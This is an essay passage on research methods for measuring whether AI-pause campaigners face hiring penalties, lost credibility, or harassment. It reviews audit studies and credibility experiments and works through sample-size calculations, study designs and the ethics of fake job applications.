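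### Fictitious job applicants

Rejected applicants rarely learn why, so researchers measure discrimination in hiring with audit studies. The researchers send employers matched applications that differ in one detail and compare how many get a reply.

The sociologist András Tilcsik published one of the best-known audit studies in 2011. He applied for 1,769 jobs in seven US states, sending each employer résumés from two fictional men. One had been treasurer of a gay organisation at college and the other of a small left-wing group. Employers called back 7.2% of the first man's applications and 11.5% of the second's. Tilcsik chose a left-wing group for comparison so that any dislike of left-wing politics would count against both men and not be mistaken for a penalty for being gay. Harvard Kennedy School's *Discrimination against Queer Women in the U.S. Workforce* summarises a later audit, in which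 LGBTQ women also received fewer invitations to interview.

Around the time of the 2012 US election, Karen Gift and Thomas Gift tested whether political allegiance affected job applicants' chances of a callback. They sent 1,200 résumés from fictional recent graduates to employers in two counties, one very liberal (Alameda in California) and one very conservative (Collin in Texas). Some résumés suggested that the applicant was a Democrat or a Republican, and the others didn't indicate a party. Science 2.0 reports that 13% of applicants received a callback. Supporters of the locally unpopular party were less likely to receive one than applicants with no stated politics, while supporters of the popular party were no more likely to.

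Those 13% amount to about 156 callbacks, or about 26 for each of the three kinds of résumé in each of the two counties, so a handful of employers could have changed the result. The Polarization Research Lab also points out that the researchers apparently chose which jobs suited their applicants and did not publish their data. It would like the experiment repeated in more places.

In *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring* (Abel, Robbett and Stone, 2025), participants acted as employers and decided the highest wage they would offer each candidate, knowing only the candidate's demographic characteristics, education and party. Both Democrats and Republicans offered about 7.5% less to supporters of the other party. Wage offers measure the size of the penalty more finely than callbacks can, but the participants were not choosing someone they would have to work with.

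These political experiments are only a rough guide to the costs of AI advocacy. Politicians in both main US parties have expressed alarm about AI, so an employer can't infer much about an applicant's party from a role in a pause campaign. The employer's industry probably matters more than its county. A hospital may not care, while a company that sells AI products may wonder whether the applicant would protest outside its offices.

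### Does advocacy make a scientist less credible?

Campaigners also worry that people will stop trusting their expertise. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues tested this on 1,235 Americans (Pacific Standard, *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*). Each participant read a biography of a fictional scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts (a co-author's account in The Conversation). The posts had six levels of advocacy, from a bare statement about carbon dioxide levels to a recommendation to limit emissions from coal plants (Eos). Wilson lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and the loss was slight.

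Kotcher's team suspected that people were reacting to the particular proposal and not to advocacy as such. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on 2,453 Americans. Each participant read an opinion piece by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, in which he gave only information, proposed a law to warn the public, or proposed a law to impose a solution. His credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale when he proposed compulsory flu shots, rose by 0.26 when he proposed compulsory measures against severe weather, and hardly changed when he proposed them for climate change. A 2019 correction changed some of the other figures but not the conclusions.

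Advocacy can even increase a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) showed 996 Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which the professor urged everyone to remove their tiles and mentioned removing his own. On average, readers found the professor more credible in the second version, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. The researchers chose the topic partly because few people object to it, so the study is a poor model for a demand to halt a trillion-dollar industry.

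Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, asked 2,856 Americans to read about a protest against oil and gas drilling, which was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that led to arrests. A scientist who joined the protest was no less credible to readers than one who publicly endorsed it without joining, and joining did not lower the credibility of environmental scientists in general. Because the comparison was with a scientist who had endorsed the protest, the experiment would have missed any damage that endorsement itself did to the scientist's credibility.

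Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, point out this gap and compare scientists who are activists with scientists who are not. In their first study, 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, and agreed with both about equally. In the second study, with 636 participants, the activist organised street protests and had been arrested for blocking trains. Participants rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, and those of a scientist who only taught and did research at 8.15. They also trusted the activist's whole field slightly less.

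The second result is a warning to protesters, but the experiment may exaggerate the effect. Each participant read both profiles, which makes the contrast more obvious than it would be in ordinary life. The other scientist's profile was also flattering. It mentioned openly answering students' questions and providing "evidence-based information", and part of the gap may reflect participants' approval of that openness. A score of 6.71 is still well above the middle of the scale.

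Opposite reactions can also offset each other in an average. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken before and after the 2017 March for Science, in which American liberals became more positive about scientists and conservatives became more negative. An AI researcher who joins a protest might similarly gain standing with the public and lose it among people who build AI.

If AI resembles climate change, stating a probability of extinction should damage a researcher's credibility only slightly, calling for a ban should damage it more among people who oppose one, and blocking a company's doors should damage it most. Researchers could test this cheaply by repeating the Dave Wilson experiment with Wilson presented as a computer scientist. They should show some of the profiles to engineers and managers as well as to the public.

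### A hiring experiment for AI campaigners

An audit study could measure whether employers avoid people who campaign about AI. Researchers would write two résumés with equivalent degrees, skills and work history. One applicant would have volunteered as an organiser for a campaign to pause AI, and the other would have done the same work for an unrelated charity, such as a food bank. They would randomly assign the résumés to job openings and count the callbacks.

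The number of applications depends mostly on how small a penalty they want to detect. A standard formula for comparing two rates is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of applications in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two callback rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the callback rate falls from 10% to 8%, the square brackets contain 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636. Dividing by 0.02² gives 409, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 3,200. The same formula applies to other losses:

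| Loss | Comparison group | Campaigners | People or applications needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback, small penalty | 10% | 8% | About 3,200 |
| Callback, large penalty | 30% | 20% | About 290 |
| Job loss within a year, small difference | 4% | 5% | About 6,700 |
| Job loss within a year, larger difference | 2% | 5% | About 580 |
| Online abuse within a year | 30% | 40% | About 350 |

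Sending both résumés to the same employer would usually reduce these numbers somewhat, because each employer would serve as its own comparison, but the employer would be more likely to notice two suspiciously similar applicants.

A food bank volunteer is not an ideal comparison, because employers who preferred that applicant might dislike either campaigns about AI or protesters of any kind. Tilcsik chose a left-wing group to avoid the same kind of ambiguity. Adding a climate protester would help separate the two explanations. A fourth applicant could volunteer for a group that teaches the public about AI risk without asking for a pause, which would separate employers' reactions to the belief from their reactions to the policy. Each extra type of résumé adds another 3,200 applications if the researchers want to detect a small penalty.

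The résumé should also describe the campaign in a few words. A recruiter who has never heard of PauseAI can't penalise someone for joining it, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the recruiter tolerates such campaigning. In real life, the recruiter might find out about the campaigning by searching for the applicant's name, so another version of the experiment could mention it only in an online profile.

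### Too few employers

This experiment would be feasible in the general job market for programmers or marketing staff, which has plenty of openings. Campaigners could learn from it what might happen if they had to look for ordinary work, which matters a great deal to volunteers with mortgages. But they would learn little about their job prospects at AI safety organisations or the leading AI companies.

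Suppose there were 200 employers in AI safety, each with five suitable openings a year. Even if researchers sent both résumés to every opening, they would need more than three years to detect a fall from 10% to 8%, and each employer would receive ten fake applications a year. A large AI company has many more openings, but a thousand applications to one company would mostly measure how that company's recruiters behave.

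The applicants would also be hard to fake. Gift and Gift applied for entry-level jobs because employers were unlikely to check a recent graduate's history closely. Someone hiring an AI safety researcher will read the applicant's papers, look at their code and perhaps ask a mutual friend about them. The field is so small that an applicant nobody had met would raise suspicion, whichever charity they had volunteered for.

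### The ethics of fake applications

Employers in an audit study don't know that they are taking part and can't refuse. Researchers usually defend this on the grounds that asking for consent would change how employers behave. They can still limit the harm. Gift and Gift told employers who responded that the applicant had taken another job, and kept employers' names out of their published data.

The harm would not be trivial, though. With 3,200 applications in each group and callback rates of 10% and 8%, 576 employers would try to contact someone who does not exist. Some might put off calling a real applicant in the meantime. A large company can easily absorb the wasted effort, but a nonprofit with four staff may lose a day.

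The experiment could also harm campaigners. If AI safety employers found out that some applicants from pause campaigns were fake, they might become wary of real ones, and the experiment would create the penalty it was meant to measure. If an employer called the campaign to check a reference, the campaign would have to lie or reveal the experiment. Researchers should therefore ask the campaign's permission before using its name, or invent a campaign. The case for deception is reasonable in the general job market, where each employer would see one or two applications, but it is weak in AI safety, where the same few people would bear the burden repeatedly and the experiment would probably fail anyway.

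### Asking hiring managers openly

Researchers could instead ask hiring managers to judge candidates the managers know are fictional. *Does ideology influence hiring in China* (Pan and Zhang, 2022) combined a large résumé audit with a conjoint experiment, in which hiring managers judge candidates whose characteristics vary at random. Because many details change at once, managers can't easily tell which one interests the researchers.

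In a study of AI campaigning, the candidates' degrees, experience, references and volunteer work could all vary. If 150 managers each decided whether to interview ten candidates, half of whom had campaigned for a pause, the researchers would have 750 decisions about campaigners and 750 about the other candidates. That would be enough, by the formula above, to detect a fall in the interview rate from 50% to about 43%. The real experiment would probably be somewhat less precise, because ten decisions by one manager provide less information than one decision by each of ten managers.

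Managers may be more tolerant of campaigners when answering a survey than when hiring. To encourage honest answers, researchers could promise managers real job applicants who match the preferences they express, so that a dishonest answer would bring them applicants who don't suit them. Researchers could also run the general market audit alongside the survey. If managers of programmers penalise campaigners much more in the audit than in the survey, the survey probably underestimates the penalty among AI safety employers too.

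In a similar experiment, grantmakers could each score short funding proposals in which the plan, the budget and the applicant's history of public protest varied independently. This would separate doubts about a plan from reluctance to fund a protester. Outsiders could not tell the two apart in the cases of AI Safety Camp and PauseAI US. But there may be only a few dozen suitable grantmakers, so the experiment could detect only a strong aversion to funding protesters.

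### Following everyone on a list

To count dismissals, threats and lost friends, which a hiring experiment would not measure, researchers would need a full list of some group of campaigners, such as everyone who began volunteering for PauseAI or joined the staff of a campaigning nonprofit in 2027. They would survey these people when they joined and once a year afterwards, including those who had left, because a survey of current volunteers would miss anyone who quit campaigning after losing a job.

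The comparison group could be people who joined the campaign's mailing list in the same year but never took a public role. They would probably share the volunteers' worries about AI, and many would work in similar jobs. They might also be more cautious than the volunteers, so researchers should record both groups' employment history, savings and earlier activism at the start. Both groups would answer the same questions about dismissals, unsuccessful applications, threats and friendships, without having to decide whether any of these were related to AI.

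A complete list of campaigners also lets researchers calculate how far non-response could skew the results. Suppose 1,400 of 2,000 campaigners answer and 70 of them have lost a job. The share of all 2,000 who have lost a job must then be between 3.5%, if none of the other 600 have, and 33.5%, if all of them have. That range is wide, but Nature's survey of COVID-19 scientists has no comparable upper limit because nobody knows how many people could have answered. Researchers could narrow the range for campaigners by telephoning a random sample of the 600 or checking their public career profiles.

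The survey would detect common costs much better than rare ones. A few hundred people in each group would be enough to show whether campaigning raises the yearly rate of online abuse from 30% to 40%. But distinguishing a 5% rate of job loss from a 4% rate would take about 6,700 people in each group, and there may not be that many active campaigners in the world. The researchers would have to combine several years of data or accept that they can detect only a large increase in job loss.

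They would also have to protect the list. OpenAI's lawyers have asked small nonprofits for private communications, and a file that connects named campaigners with their employers, quarrels and finances could do serious damage if it leaked. A university with no ties to the campaign or the AI companies could store the names separately from the answers and destroy the link between them when the study ends.
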